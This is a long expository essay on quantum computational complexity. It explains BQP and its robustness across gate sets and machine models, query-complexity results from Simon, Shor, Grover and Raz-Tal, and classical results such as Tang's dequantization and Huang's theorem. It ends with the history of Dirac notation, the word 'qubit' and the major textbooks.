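Suppose a gate could rotate a qubit by an angle whose digits, suitably spaced, record whether each program in a list ever halts. Repeating the gate magnifies the angle, so after a number of repetitions exponential in k, a few measurements reveal the kth answer. This is too slow if the input is short. But if the kth program is specified by an input of length 2ᵏ, the number of repetitions is polynomial in the input length, so BQP would contain a problem that no computer can solve.

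Fortnow says this "feels like cheating", because whoever builds the gate must already know the answers. He notes that a coin with a carefully chosen bias allows a similar trick, so the problem is not specific to quantum mechanics. The remedy is to require that an ordinary computer can find the kth digit of every entry in time polynomial in k. All the universal lists above meet this condition.

### Repeating the computation 101 times

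The definition requires a correct answer with probability at least 2/3. Approximate gates may lower that probability from 2/3 to, say, 0.66, but repeating the computation raises it well above 2/3.

Suppose each run is right with probability exactly 2/3, and take the majority answer of 101 runs. The majority is wrong only if at most 50 runs are right. Any particular sequence of results with at most 50 right answers has probability at most (2/3)⁵⁰ × (1/3)⁵¹. Exactly half of the 2¹⁰¹ possible sequences are of this kind, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most

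2¹⁰⁰ × (2/3)⁵⁰ × (1/3)⁵¹ = (8/9)⁵⁰ / 3 ≈ 0.0009.

The exact figure is lower, about 1 in 3,700. With 1,001 runs, the same formula gives (8/9)⁵⁰⁰ / 3, which is less than 1 in 10²⁶. If each run is right with probability 0.66, the chance of error after 101 runs is still well below 1 in 1,000.

Watrous gives the general rule that any two thresholds define BQP as long as the gap between them shrinks no faster than 1 divided by a polynomial in the input length. Detecting an exponentially small gap would take exponentially many runs.

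Low error also makes it possible to build large algorithms out of smaller ones. A BQP algorithm can use another as a subroutine, repeating it enough times to make its error negligible and then running it backwards to clear the working qubits. The combined algorithm is still a BQP algorithm.

### Machines that do not apply gates one by one

Theorists have also compared circuits with machines that work quite differently. The oldest example is Yao's result that circuits can replace a quantum Turing machine. In T steps, the machine can reach only about 2T cells of its tape, so a circuit can apply a small group of gates to every cell at every step using a number of gates proportional to T². *A Schematic Definition of Quantum Polynomial Time Computability* (2018) notes that the two models match only if a classical program writes out the circuits.

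Adiabatic computing starts with a physical system in its lowest-energy state. The operator slowly changes the forces on the system until its new lowest-energy state encodes the answer. Aaronson explains in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that the system stays in the lowest-energy state if the change is slow enough, and that the hard question is how slow it has to be. A circuit can simulate the process by dividing it into many short steps.

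Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved the other direction in 2004. For any circuit of T gates, they described an adiabatic process that ends in a superposition of the circuit's states at every step, each labelled with its step number. Measuring the label may give an early step, but adding many idle steps to the end of the circuit makes the measurement likely to give the finished computation. The process takes time polynomial in T. But van Dam, Mosca and Vazirani constructed logic puzzles on which one well-known adiabatic algorithm takes exponential time.

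In measurement-based computing, introduced by Robert Raussendorf and Hans Briegel in 2001, the operator prepares a large grid of entangled qubits and then measures them one at a time. The result of each measurement determines how to carry out later ones. Simulating one ordinary gate uses up a constant number of qubits from the grid. An ordinary circuit can also simulate a measurement-based computation by preparing the grid and postponing the measurements, as described earlier.

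Topological computing uses anyons, which are particle-like disturbances in a thin material. Moving two anyons around each other applies a gate that depends only on how their paths wind, so small wobbles in the paths make no difference. Michael Freedman, Kitaev, Michael Larsen and Zhenghan Wang showed in papers around 2002 that circuits can simulate such systems efficiently and that some types of anyon give a universal set of gates. For those types, the Solovay-Kitaev theorem gives a way to translate an ordinary circuit into a pattern of windings, but other types are not universal.

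Theorists call all these models equivalent, meaning that each can simulate the others with polynomial overhead. BQP therefore contains the same problems in every model, but the overhead can still matter when choosing which machine to build. A translation that turns T steps into T⁵ is polynomial, yet it turns a thousand steps into 10¹⁵. An exponential advantage over classical computers survives such overhead. But if a quantum algorithm only reduces N steps to √N, a translation that squares the number of steps removes the advantage entirely.

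### Between BPP and PSPACE

With the gates settled, one can prove where BQP lies among the classical classes using only Hadamard and Toffoli gates.

BPP lies inside BQP because a Hadamard gate can replace a coin flip. Each coin gets its own qubit, which starts at 0 and passes through a Hadamard gate. Toffoli gates then carry out the rest of the classical program. If the program uses r coins, there are 2ʳ paths, each with amplitude 1/√(2ʳ) and so probability 1/2ʳ, the same as for r real coins. Toffoli gates are reversible, so no two paths can end in the same string of bits, and their amplitudes cannot cancel. The circuit therefore gives each answer with the same probability as the classical program.

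With these gates, the earlier proof that BQP lies inside PSPACE reduces to counting paths. In a circuit with h Hadamard gates, each Hadamard splits every path in two, so the starting string leads to 2ʰ paths, each with amplitude +1/√(2ʰ) or −1/√(2ʰ). The amplitude of a final string is the number of positive paths that reach it minus the number of negative ones, divided by √(2ʰ). In the earlier example with two Hadamards, two positive paths reached 0, so its amplitude was (2 − 0)/√4 = 1. One positive and one negative path reached 1, so its amplitude was (1 − 1)/√4 = 0.

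The counts never exceed 2ʰ, so a classical computer that follows the paths one at a time can keep each count in about h bits of memory.

A similar count gives a sharper bound. PP is the class of problems for which a classical computer with random bits says yes with probability above 1/2 when the answer is yes, and at most 1/2 when it is no. PP lies inside PSPACE. Unlike BPP, it requires no gap between the two cases. A machine of this kind can imitate the quantum circuit as follows:

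1. Pick two paths at random and follow both to the end.
2. If they reach the same string, with output bit 1, say yes if their signs agree and no if they differ.
3. Otherwise, flip a fair coin.

Let p be the probability that the quantum circuit outputs 1. When the counts for a string are squared, pairs of paths with equal signs add to the total and pairs with opposite signs subtract from it. The machine therefore accepts with probability 1/2 + p/2ʰ⁺¹. Biasing the machine towards rejection by 1/2ʰ⁺² changes this to 1/2 + (p − 1/2)/2ʰ⁺¹. This probability is above 1/2 when p is at least 2/3 and below 1/2 when p is at most 1/3, which meets the definition of PP. The machine is unusable in practice because, for a hundred Hadamard gates, the difference from 1/2 is smaller than 1 in 10³⁰.

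Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang first proved that BQP lies inside PP. Aaronson proved it independently about a year later. It was his first result in complexity theory, and he says he might never have entered the field if he had known of their work. Fortnow and John Rogers later placed BQP in a smaller class, AWPP.

Most researchers believe that BQP is larger than BPP, because BQP contains problems, such as factoring large numbers, that nobody knows how to solve quickly on a classical computer. They can prove a difference only when the input is a hidden function that the computer must query.

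### Where the details do matter

All these translations leave a small error, which is harmless only if the complexity class's definition tolerates errors. EQP, the zero-error version of BQP, requires the circuit to output 1 with probability exactly 1 when the answer is yes and exactly 0 when it is no. If a new list of gates changes a probability from 1 to 0.999999, the algorithm no longer qualifies, and repeating it cannot restore certainty.

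For example, a circuit made from the 3/5 and 4/5 gate and the controlled-NOT has only rational amplitudes, so it can never produce exactly 1/√2. An algorithm that relies on exact cancellation after Hadamard gates may therefore have no exact equivalent using these gates. Fenner includes EQP among the classes for which the choice of gates "largely does not matter", but Fortnow warns that approximating gate entries may take an algorithm out of EQP.

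Fortnow also had doubts about computations with very little memory, because a circuit that measures only at the end needs a new qubit for every coin flip. The later constructions described above postpone measurements without many extra qubits and have largely removed this difficulty.

### From an ideal circuit to a device

These facts let theorists prove results about quantum computers without choosing the gates or hardware. When Peter Shor published his factoring algorithm in 1994, nobody had built a useful quantum computer or knew what one would be made of, but he could assume ideal gates. Engineers with a different universal gate set can replace each of his gates with a sequence of their own gates, make the sequences accurate enough to keep the total error small, and repeat the computation if necessary. Error correction has to make the gates reliable enough, but Shor's proof that the algorithm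 takes a polynomial number of steps remains valid.

Proofs that a problem is hard also carry over from one gate set to another. Serry and Liu studied a standard problem in control engineering, which is to find the total energy a damped system gives off after an initial push. A short program describes each of their systems, even though the system has exponentially many variables. They showed how to turn any BQP circuit into such a system, so that the energy equals the square of the probability that the circuit outputs 1. They replace the circuit's original gates with ones whose matrix entries are 0, ±1/2 and ±1, which shifts this probability slightly. The proof still works as long as the probability is at least 3/5 when the answer is yes and at most 2/5 when it is no.

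They also gave a quantum algorithm for the energy problem. The problem is BQP-complete, meaning it is in BQP and a fast method for it could be used to solve every other problem in BQP quickly. A classical computer therefore cannot solve all cases in polynomial time unless BPP and BQP are the same, and this holds whatever the first useful quantum computers are made of. The result concerns the hardest cases. Serry and Liu show that a simple classical method finds the energy quickly when the damping stays above a fixed strength and the required accuracy is fixed.

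## Query problems and what computer scientists proved with them

A general proof that quantum computers are faster than classical ones would also separate PSPACE from P, so theorists often turn to the query model, which simplifies the circuit model further. The input is a function inside a sealed box, also called an oracle. The computer sends the box a string of bits and gets back the function's value. Theorists count only these queries and ignore all other gates.

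Proving that an ordinary problem takes many steps requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. In the query model, one only has to show that a small number of query answers doesn't determine the result. For example, a classical algorithm that must decide with certainty whether a list of N bits contains a 1 may have to look at all N, because the only 1 may be in the last place it looks.

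The box has to be reversible to fit into a quantum circuit. *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*, by Beals, Buhrman and colleagues, uses the standard form, in which the box receives a position in the list and one extra bit. The box leaves the position unchanged and flips the extra bit if the list has a 1 there. A quantum computer can therefore query a superposition of positions. Between queries, it applies gates that do not depend on the hidden list.

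Counting queries can also leave out the work that matters in a problem. Beals and colleagues observe that classical and quantum computers both need about N queries to read an N-bit number, and that the known difference between them in factoring it lies entirely in the computation after it has been read.

### Finding a hidden string with one query

Bernstein and Vazirani devised a problem in which the box contains a secret string of n bits. The box returns 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in the places where the secret string has a 1, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the string.

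Suppose the string is 101. A classical computer can query 100, 010 and 001, and the answers 1, 0 and 1 are the bits of the secret string. Two queries are not enough, because they allow only four pairs of answers and there are eight possible strings. In general, a classical computer needs n queries for an n-bit string.

A quantum computer needs one query. Mermin's *Copenhagen Computation* explains why, using only Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates. The circuit has three input qubits that start at 0 and an output qubit that starts at 1. It applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit, queries the box, and applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit again. For the secret 101, the box is equivalent to two controlled-NOT gates, one that flips the output qubit if the first input qubit is 1 and another that flips it if the third is 1.

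Mermin's explanation rests on the fact that Hadamards on both sides of a controlled-NOT exchange the roles of its two qubits. The following amplitudes show this for a gate in which the left qubit controls the right one:

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the left qubit at 0 and the right at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hadamard on both qubits | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Controlled-NOT | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
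| Hadamard on both qubits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The left qubit has flipped and the right one has stayed at 1, as if the right qubit had been the control. In the full circuit, one can imagine two extra Hadamards on the output qubit between the controlled-NOTs. They cancel, so they change nothing, but each controlled-NOT now has Hadamards on both sides. The output qubit therefore acts as the control in both gates. Since it is 1, the first and third input qubits flip, and measuring the three input qubits gives 101.

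The usual explanation is that the computer evaluates the function on all 2ⁿ inputs at once and then makes the unwanted results cancel. Some people describe this as computing in 2ⁿ parallel universes, but Mermin's explanation needs only one. He adds that swapping two ordinary bits also exchanges control and target, but a swap acts on both bits together, and several swaps get mixed up with one another when one tries to move them outside the box. A Hadamard acts on one qubit at a time, so the solver can apply it without opening the box.

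Reducing n queries to one is only a polynomial advantage. Watrous reports that Bernstein and Vazirani then used this problem as the base case of a more complicated one, recursive Fourier sampling. Recursive Fourier sampling was the first query problem on which quantum algorithms had a more than polynomial advantage over classical algorithms with random bits.

### Simon's problem and Shor's algorithm

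Daniel Simon found a much larger gap. He reportedly set out to prove that quantum computers are no more powerful than ordinary ones (Shor, 2022, *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*). *On the Power of Quantum Computation* (Simon, 1997) considers a function on n-bit strings that is promised to be one of two kinds. Either every input has a different value, or there is a secret string s, not all zeros, such that two different inputs have the same value if and only if they differ in exactly the positions where s has a 1. The task is to decide which case holds and to find s if it exists.

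For example, if s is 110, the pairs of inputs that share a value are 000 and 110, 001 and 111, 010 and 100, and 011 and 101. A classical computer has to find two inputs with the same value. After k queries, it has compared k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair tests only one candidate for s. For n = 100, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, so it needs about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, queries.

Simon's quantum routine uses one query:

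1. Apply a Hadamard gate to each of n qubits that start at 0.
2. Query the box and store the function's value in other qubits.
3. Apply a Hadamard to each of the first n qubits again and measure them.

The inputs 000 and 110 share a value, and two paths lead from that value to each possible measurement result, one through each input. The second round of Hadamards gives a path a minus sign for every place where both the input and the result have a 1. For the result 100, the path through 000 has no minus sign and the path through 110 has one, so they cancel. For 001, neither path has a minus sign, so they add. The remaining results, here 000, 001, 110 and 111, are those that share an even number of 1s with s.

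Each run therefore gives a clue about s. The result 001 shows that the third bit of s is 0, and the result 110 shows that the first two bits are equal. Since s is not 000, it must be 110. The solver can check this by querying 000 and 110, which would give different values if no two inputs shared a value. For n = 100, about a hundred runs are enough. *Quantum Computing* notes that researchers have since used Simon's algorithm to break some classical cryptographic systems, although the problem looked contrived.

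Shor saw the paper while on a conference committee, which rejected it although he argued for it. He noticed that s is a kind of period, because adding it to an input, bit by bit, leaves the function's value unchanged. The discrete logarithm problem, on which some cryptographic systems rely, also involves a period, but in ordinary arithmetic. Shor had to replace Simon's Hadamards with a different Fourier transform, an operation that picks out periods. He first solved a special case that classical computers could already handle, then the general case in April 1994, and factoring later the same week. The powers of 7 show how a period helps to factor 15. When divided by 15, they leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the neighbouring numbers 48 and 50 share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For large numbers, finding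 the period is the only step that needs a quantum computer.

An efficient circuit can calculate the remainders, so Shor's method needs no sealed box and is an ordinary BQP algorithm. But Simon's proof that classical computers are slow applies only when the function is in a sealed box. For factoring and discrete logarithms, Shor (1994) could report only that all known classical algorithms take more than polynomial time.

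### The square-root limit on search

Shor's result raised the question of whether quantum computers could quickly solve every problem in NP, such as finding an input that makes a given circuit output 1. A solver that treats the circuit as a sealed box has to search N = 2ⁿ possible inputs for a marked one.

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that searching N inputs for the one that returns 1 takes at least on the order of √N queries. Their argument, simplified, starts by running the algorithm on an empty box, which returns 0 for every input. Each query spreads its probability over the N inputs. Over T queries these shares add up to T, so at least one input receives a total of T/N or less.

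Marking that input, so that the box returns 1 for it, changes each query's effect only on the part of the state that queries that input. This moves the state by at most twice the square root of that input's share. The total movement is largest when the share is the same in every query, namely 1/N. As with approximate gates, later steps do not enlarge the distance, so after T queries the two final states are at most 2T/√N apart.

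The chance of answering "yes" can differ by at most 4T/√N between the two boxes, by the earlier rule for nearby states. A correct algorithm must have a chance of at most 1/3 for one box and at least 2/3 for the other, so T must be at least √N/12. For a trillion inputs, this is about 83,000 queries. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm uses about 785,000, while a classical search takes half a trillion on average.

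A quantum search outperforms a classical one because the amplitude of the correct input grows steadily with each query, and the probability of success is the square of that amplitude. After k queries, a classical search has succeeded with probability k/N, while Bennett and colleagues give about 4k²/N for a quantum search when k is small. No algorithm can make the amplitude grow much faster, because the correct input is not known in advance.

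The paper stresses that its theorem does not show that NP lies outside BQP. A real circuit has gates that the solver can examine, and a faster method might use them. The theorem shows only that a faster method must use more than the circuit's inputs and outputs.

### The polynomial method and parity

The parity problem asks whether a list of N bits contains an odd number of 1s. Beals and colleagues proved that a quantum computer needs N/2 queries to solve it. They did this by turning any algorithm into a polynomial.

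Before the first query, the amplitudes do not depend on the hidden bits. Suppose the computer then queries position i, with amplitude α for the extra bit being 0 and β for it being 1. If the hidden bit xᵢ is 1, the box swaps these amplitudes. The new amplitude for 0 is (1 − xᵢ)α + xᵢβ, a polynomial of degree 1 in the hidden bits. Each further query raises the degree by at most 1. The gates between queries don't raise the degree, because they only multiply amplitudes by fixed numbers and add them. After T queries, the amplitudes have degree at most T. The probability of any result has degree at most 2T, because it is a sum of squared magnitudes of amplitudes.

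Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in the 1960s that averaging such a polynomial over all lists with k ones gives a polynomial in k alone, of no higher degree. For parity with four bits, an algorithm with error at most 1/3 has to satisfy the following:

| Number of 1s in the list | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of answering "odd" | at most 1/3 | at least 2/3 | at most 1/3 | at least 2/3 | at most 1/3 |

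The graph crosses the height 1/2 four times, so the polynomial has degree at least 4. Since the degree is at most 2T, the algorithm needs at least two queries. With N bits there are N crossings, so the algorithm needs at least N/2 queries.

This number is also enough, because one query can determine whether two hidden bits are equal. The computer queries both positions in an equal superposition, with the extra bit in the state (1/√2, −1/√2), so flipping the extra bit reverses the sign of the amplitude. If the hidden bits are equal, the two positions have the same sign, and a Hadamard gate turns the position qubit into 0. If the hidden bits differ, the signs differ and the result is 1. The computer does this for N/2 pairs and combines the answers.

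*Strong Selective and List-Decoding Direct Product Theorems for Quantum Query Complexity* (2026) includes a short direct proof that no algorithm using fewer than N/2 queries does better than a coin toss on a random list.

Beals and colleagues also proved that an exponential gain requires a promise like Simon's. If a yes-or-no problem allows every possible list as input and a quantum computer solves it with T queries, a classical computer can solve it with at most about T⁶ queries.

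### Raz and Tal's theorem, and the limits of oracles

In 2000, Fortnow listed as an open question whether BQP lies inside the polynomial hierarchy, a family of complexity classes between P and PSPACE. Deciding who wins the earlier game, in which two players take turns fixing a circuit's input bits, can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE if the number of turns grows with the circuit. If the number of turns is fixed, the problem is in the polynomial hierarchy, no matter how many bits each player sets per turn. NP corresponds to a single turn.

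Ran Raz and Avishay Tal answered the oracle version of the question in 2018. They adapted a problem of Aaronson's, in which the box holds two lists of bits and the task is to detect whether one is correlated with the Fourier transform of the other. With one query, a quantum computer can beat chance by about 1/log N for lists of length N. Raz and Tal showed that methods from the polynomial hierarchy beat chance by at most about 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the box contains many independent pairs of lists, the quantum computer's larger margin is enough for a reliable answer.

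Raz and Tal's proof is mainly about classical circuits. "There is a move such that, for every reply, the first player wins" can be written as a large OR gate fed by large AND gates. A game with a fixed number of turns therefore becomes a circuit with a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists had studied such circuits since the early 1980s, so they could build on that work.

The theorem does not prove that BQP lies outside the polynomial hierarchy when there is no oracle. Fortnow and Michael Sipser showed in 1988 that, with a suitable oracle, some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proofs. Two years later, Shamir proved that without an oracle, every problem in PSPACE has one. An oracle separation rules out proofs of containment that would work for every oracle, but it is weaker evidence about problems whose structure the solver can inspect.

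A random oracle might give better evidence, because its answers come from coin flips and contain no planted pattern. Fortnow and Rogers asked whether BQP is larger than BPP in that setting, and the question is still open. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009), Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that if a conjecture of theirs about queries is true, then under suitable assumptions a random-oracle separation would be as hard to prove as a separation without an oracle.

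*Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (2026) strengthens this link. Assuming an unproved conjecture, it shows that the promise versions of BPP and BQP differ with a random oracle if and only if they differ without one. It also proves, without the conjecture, a similar equivalence for shallow quantum circuits compared with classical computers that may take slightly more than polynomial time. Proving that these circuits have an advantage with a random oracle would therefore be no easier than proving it without one.

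### Results that needed little or no physics

Shor was only partly an outsider. He majored in mathematics at Caltech but took several physics courses, then studied applied mathematics at MIT. He thinks the physics courses helped him understand a 1992 talk by Vazirani better than other computer scientists did. His algorithm relies on Fourier transforms and number theory. In the late 1980s he had given up on a problem in quantum cryptography because he could not see how to formalise quantum mechanics for a rigorous proof.

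Ewin Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018) is about a table of customers and products in which a few types of taste explain most of the ratings. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash gave a quantum algorithm that recommends a product in time polynomial in the logarithm of the table's size. The classical algorithms known at the time took exponentially longer.

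Tang examined the data structure that the quantum algorithm needed to quickly turn a row of the table into amplitudes. For a row with entries 3, 4 and 0, the amplitudes are 3/5, 4/5 and 0, so a measurement picks the first product with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. The same data structure lets a classical computer pick products with these probabilities. Tang proved that a classical computer can combine this sampling with known methods for approximating a large table from a small sample, and so make recommendations only polynomially slower than the quantum algorithm.

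The result helped quantum researchers by showing that the supposed exponential advantage came from the assumption about data. It also led to similar classical algorithms for other problems. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) concludes that the remaining gap is a fourth power and that this bound is tight.

Hao Huang's 2019 theorem, which did not mention quantum computers, settled a question that Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy had asked in 1992. They wanted to know whether a yes-or-no function with low sensitivity must also be simple by other measures, such as the degree of the polynomial that represents it. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of bits that can each change the answer when flipped alone.

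Earlier work had reduced this to asking whether any choice of more than half the corners of an N-dimensional cube must include a corner with many chosen neighbours. Huang proved that some chosen corner must have at least √N. He gave each edge a plus or minus sign so that the two-step paths between any two different corners cancel, much as amplitudes do. On a square, for example, three edges are positive and one is negative. The matrix of these signs, multiplied by itself, is N times the identity, and standard facts about matrices then give the bound.

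In 2020, Aaronson, Shalev Ben-David, Robin Kothari, Shravas Rao and Tal used Huang's method to improve the bound of Beals and colleagues from T⁶ to T⁴. This bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors, because researchers already knew of a function with a fourth-power gap. Huang did not have to learn the quantum model, since others had already connected quantum queries to polynomials and sensitivity.

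The theorem known as MIP* = RE did use entanglement. It concerns interactive proofs in which a checker questions two provers who cannot communicate, as in the CHSH game. In January 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that the checker can verify far more when the provers share entanglement, which might instead have helped dishonest provers coordinate their lies. Honest provers can convince the checker that a given program eventually halts, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. RE is the class of problems for which a computer can eventually confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

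This also answered a question in operator algebras, a branch of pure mathematics. In 1976, Alain Connes had asked whether finite matrices can approximate a certain kind of infinite-dimensional algebra. Later work connected this to two ways of estimating the best chance of winning a game like CHSH:

- A computer can search through strategies with more and more entangled qubits, which gives better and better lower estimates.
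- It can also calculate upper estimates, using only the requirement that the players' measurements do not affect each other.

If the answer to Connes's question were yes, the two estimates would always converge to the same number, and a computer could approximate the best chance of winning by running both until they were close. But MIP* = RE implies that no algorithm can do this for every game, because such an algorithm could decide which programs halt, so the answer to Connes's question is no.

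### Contributions that came from physics

Physics was especially important for inventing new kinds of quantum computation. Shor suspects it matters that Feynman and Deutsch were both thinking about the foundations of quantum mechanics. In his view, someone who only calculates with the rules may avoid thinking about what is strange in them and so miss possible uses.

Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone, Sam Gutmann and Michael Sipser proposed adiabatic computing in 2000. It relies on a theorem about slowly changing systems that Max Born and Vladimir Fock proved in 1928. How fast the system can change depends on the gap between its lowest energy and the next one. The circuit model has no energies, so someone who knew only gates would not have thought of this method.

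Physics has supplied an algorithm for a query problem. Two players move a marker down a binary tree, taking turns to choose left or right, and each of the N endpoints is a win for one of them. The solver queries endpoints to find out who can force a win. Ignoring constant factors, the best classical method needs about N⁰·⁷⁵³ queries, or roughly 33,000 for a million endpoints. In 2007, Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann found a quantum method that needs about √N, or roughly 1,000. They imagined sending a wave towards the tree, with the wave passing or bouncing back depending on who can force a win. Computer scientists soon translated the method into ordinary queries and gates, so later users didn't need the physics of waves.

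Alexei Kitaev's 1997 toric code protects qubits from errors. It places them on the edges of a square grid whose opposite sides are joined, forming the surface of a doughnut. A quantum computer using the code repeatedly checks groups of four neighbouring qubits. A chain of errors makes the checks at its two ends fail, and the stored information is lost only if the errors and the attempted correction together form a loop around the doughnut. A computer scientist can study this as a code, but Kitaev also described it as a material whose lowest-energy states store the information and whose failed checks behave like anyons. This led to his proposal for topological computing.

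Physicists' methods also helped measure how well the code works. In 2002, Eric Dennis, Kitaev, Andrew Landahl and John Preskill showed that the code's failure corresponds to a phase transition in a model of a disordered magnet. Existing work on such magnets indicated that the code can tolerate errors in up to about 11% of its qubits if the checks are perfect and the bit flips are independent.

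## Textbooks, notation and the entry of computer scientists

By 1993, Bernstein, Vazirani and Yao had given computer scientists a model of quantum computing that required no physics, but the model alone does not seem to have been enough to bring them in. Fortnow wrote in 2000 that the subject still scared away many potential researchers, because they thought they needed quantum mechanics and because the notation looked alien. Fenner described the same fear of physics in 2003. Neither of them counted the people who stayed away, and both wanted to win colleagues over, so they may have overstated the problem. But they knew those colleagues well, and Fortnow could point to the symbols that put them off.

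### Dirac's notation

The notation comes from Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. The symbols |0⟩ and |1⟩, called kets, stand for the amplitudes (1, 0) and (0, 1). A qubit with amplitudes 3/5 and −4/5 is written (3/5)|0⟩ − (4/5)|1⟩. A ket can also hold a string of bits, so |010⟩ is the state of three qubits that are certain to give 010, and the entangled pair from earlier is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

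A bra, such as ⟨0|, is the same list of numbers written as a row. Placing a bra before a ket means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For the qubit above, ⟨0| gives 1 × 3/5 + 0 × (−4/5) = 3/5, which is its amplitude for 0. Fortnow notes that bras rarely come up in quantum computing.

Dirac's ket notation saves space by leaving out amplitudes that are zero. If fifty qubits are in an equal superposition of all 0s and all 1s, the full list of amplitudes has about 10¹⁵ entries, but only two are nonzero, so one writes down only those two.

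Fortnow blamed the trouble on the shape of the symbols. Computer scientists group things with matching brackets, as in (a + b) or [0, 1]. A ket opens with a bar and closes with an angle bracket, so computer scientists tend to read the "⟩" as a relation such as "greater than", which makes the formula meaningless. His example of a line that such a reader could not parse came from Bennett and colleagues' paper on the limits of quantum search. Three of its four authors were computer scientists, so computer scientists working on quantum computing had already adopted the physicists' notation.

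Fortnow thought that computer scientists could easily design a more natural notation than kets, but that "we have already lost the battle." A newcomer who learned a better notation still could not have read the existing papers. He compared kets to the typesetting software that computer scientists have to use for joint papers.

The notation could quickly stop being a barrier once someone explained it. Mermin quotes a computer scientist who announced at a workshop in Chicago in January 1999 that bras and kets are "just vectors". Fortnow gave the talk that his paper is based on at the same workshop. Fenner, writing for people who did not want to know any physics, used kets from the start, even for ordinary bits. In a comment on Rudolph's blog post *Teaching quantum in junior high*, Aaronson said that he often uses kets even for linear algebra that has nothing to do with quantum mechanics.

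### Qubit or Qbit

The physicist Benjamin Schumacher introduced the word "qubit" in a 1995 paper and said that it began as a joke in a conversation with his colleague William Wootters. Mermin disliked the word and called its spelling "orthographically preposterous", since English requires a vowel after "qu". His more serious complaint was that people used "bit" both for an abstract 0 or 1 and for the physical object that stores it. He proposed "Cbit" for the classical object and "Qbit" for the quantum one, and used both terms in his 2007 textbook, *Quantum Computer Science*.

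A textbook can spread a vocabulary that researchers already use much more easily than it can replace one. Terhal (2008), reviewing Mermin's *Quantum Computer Science*, conceded that "Qbit" might be a better word than "qubit" but doubted that any individual could make people adopt it. She wondered whether a generation of students raised on the book might change that. The book became popular with teachers, but "qubit" remains the standard term.

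### What Nielsen and Chuang put in one book

In 1999, a computer scientist could learn the subject from the lecture notes of John Preskill, a physicist at Caltech, which Fortnow recommended as a detailed account from the physicists' point of view. Jozef Gruska's *Quantum Computing*, published that year, took a computer science perspective, according to Charles Bennett of IBM in *Endorsements*, a page of comments on Nielsen and Chuang's textbook. The physicist Daniel James reviewed Nielsen and Chuang's textbook for *Physics Today* in 2001. He listed several other books from 1998 onwards but thought none matched its scope or depth.

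Nielsen and Chuang's 675-page book came out in 2000. In its *Cover blurb and endorsements*, the publisher promised that readers needed no background in physics or computer science, because the book opened with a tutorial in each. The quantum mechanics tutorial builds on four postulates. Three are the rules for states, gates and measurement described earlier, and the last is the rule for combining systems, which gives two qubits four amplitudes.

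The tutorial was useful to physicists too. DiVincenzo (2001), in *Book Review on Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, wrote that conventional quantum mechanics textbooks barely mention the last rule, and that physicists then forget or misunderstand it. Both physicists and computer scientists needed the rule because entanglement depends on it.

The chapter on circuits draws each qubit as a horizontal line, with time running from left to right. A box marked H is a Hadamard gate, X flips a qubit, and Z reverses the sign of the amplitude of the 1 state. A dot joined by a vertical line to a circled plus sign is a controlled-NOT. Researchers had drawn such diagrams before. Some gate names follow the usage of computer scientists rather than physicists. Mermin reports that physicists wrote σₓ for the flip, while quantum computer scientists preferred X.

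The book also printed results that an outsider would have struggled to find. DiVincenzo pointed out that Solovay and Kitaev had reported their theorem on approximating gates without publishing it in full, and he judged the book's treatment the clearest and most complete available. Nielsen and Chuang also worked with Shor and Preskill to give the first full explanation of a proof that a well-known method of quantum cryptography is secure. The publisher's page lists 598 exercises in the current edition. Some of the original exercises were labelled "Research", and DiVincenzo thought these would involve students in current work.

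But he thought that even an advanced graduate course could cover only part of the material, and that the level was probably too high for undergraduates. He expected that a useful lower-level book would need a completely different approach, probably from other authors. The book had almost nothing on the theory of entanglement and left out communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem together. James noted that it covered experiments in only one chapter, but like DiVincenzo he expected it to become a standard text.

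Ten years later, the experimental physicist Rainer Blatt wrote that the book had "introduced a common language now widely used by a growing community." Cambridge University Press uses this remark to promote the book, and "introduced" is an overstatement, because kets, qubits and circuit diagrams all appeared in papers in the 1990s. There is better evidence that the language was common, since Blatt and David Wineland, who build devices from trapped ions, recommended the same book as Aaronson and Lov Grover, who work on algorithms and complexity. Wineland called himself a "mathematically-impaired experimentalist" and said he could start at any point in the book and grasp the basic ideas.

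### Shorter and simpler books

More than thirty textbooks on quantum information and computation appeared in the ten years to 2008. Terhal thought only a few of them taught the subject instead of summarising results. She named Nielsen and Chuang's textbook, Mermin's book, and *Classical and Quantum Computation* (2002) by Kitaev, Alexander Shen and Mikhail Vyalyi, which is more oriented towards computer science.

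Mermin's 220-page book grew out of six years of lectures to a mixed audience at Cornell. He covers fewer topics than Nielsen and Chuang but works through them in detail, including the number theory behind Shor's algorithm. He gives little background on classical computer science. Terhal therefore thought the book ideal for natural science students, but warned that computer science students might miss the connection to the wider theory of computation.

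Simpler books followed, as DiVincenzo had expected. *Quantum Undergraduate Education and Scientific Training* (2021), the report of a workshop on teaching, lists seven introductory texts, none of them by Nielsen, Chuang or Mermin.

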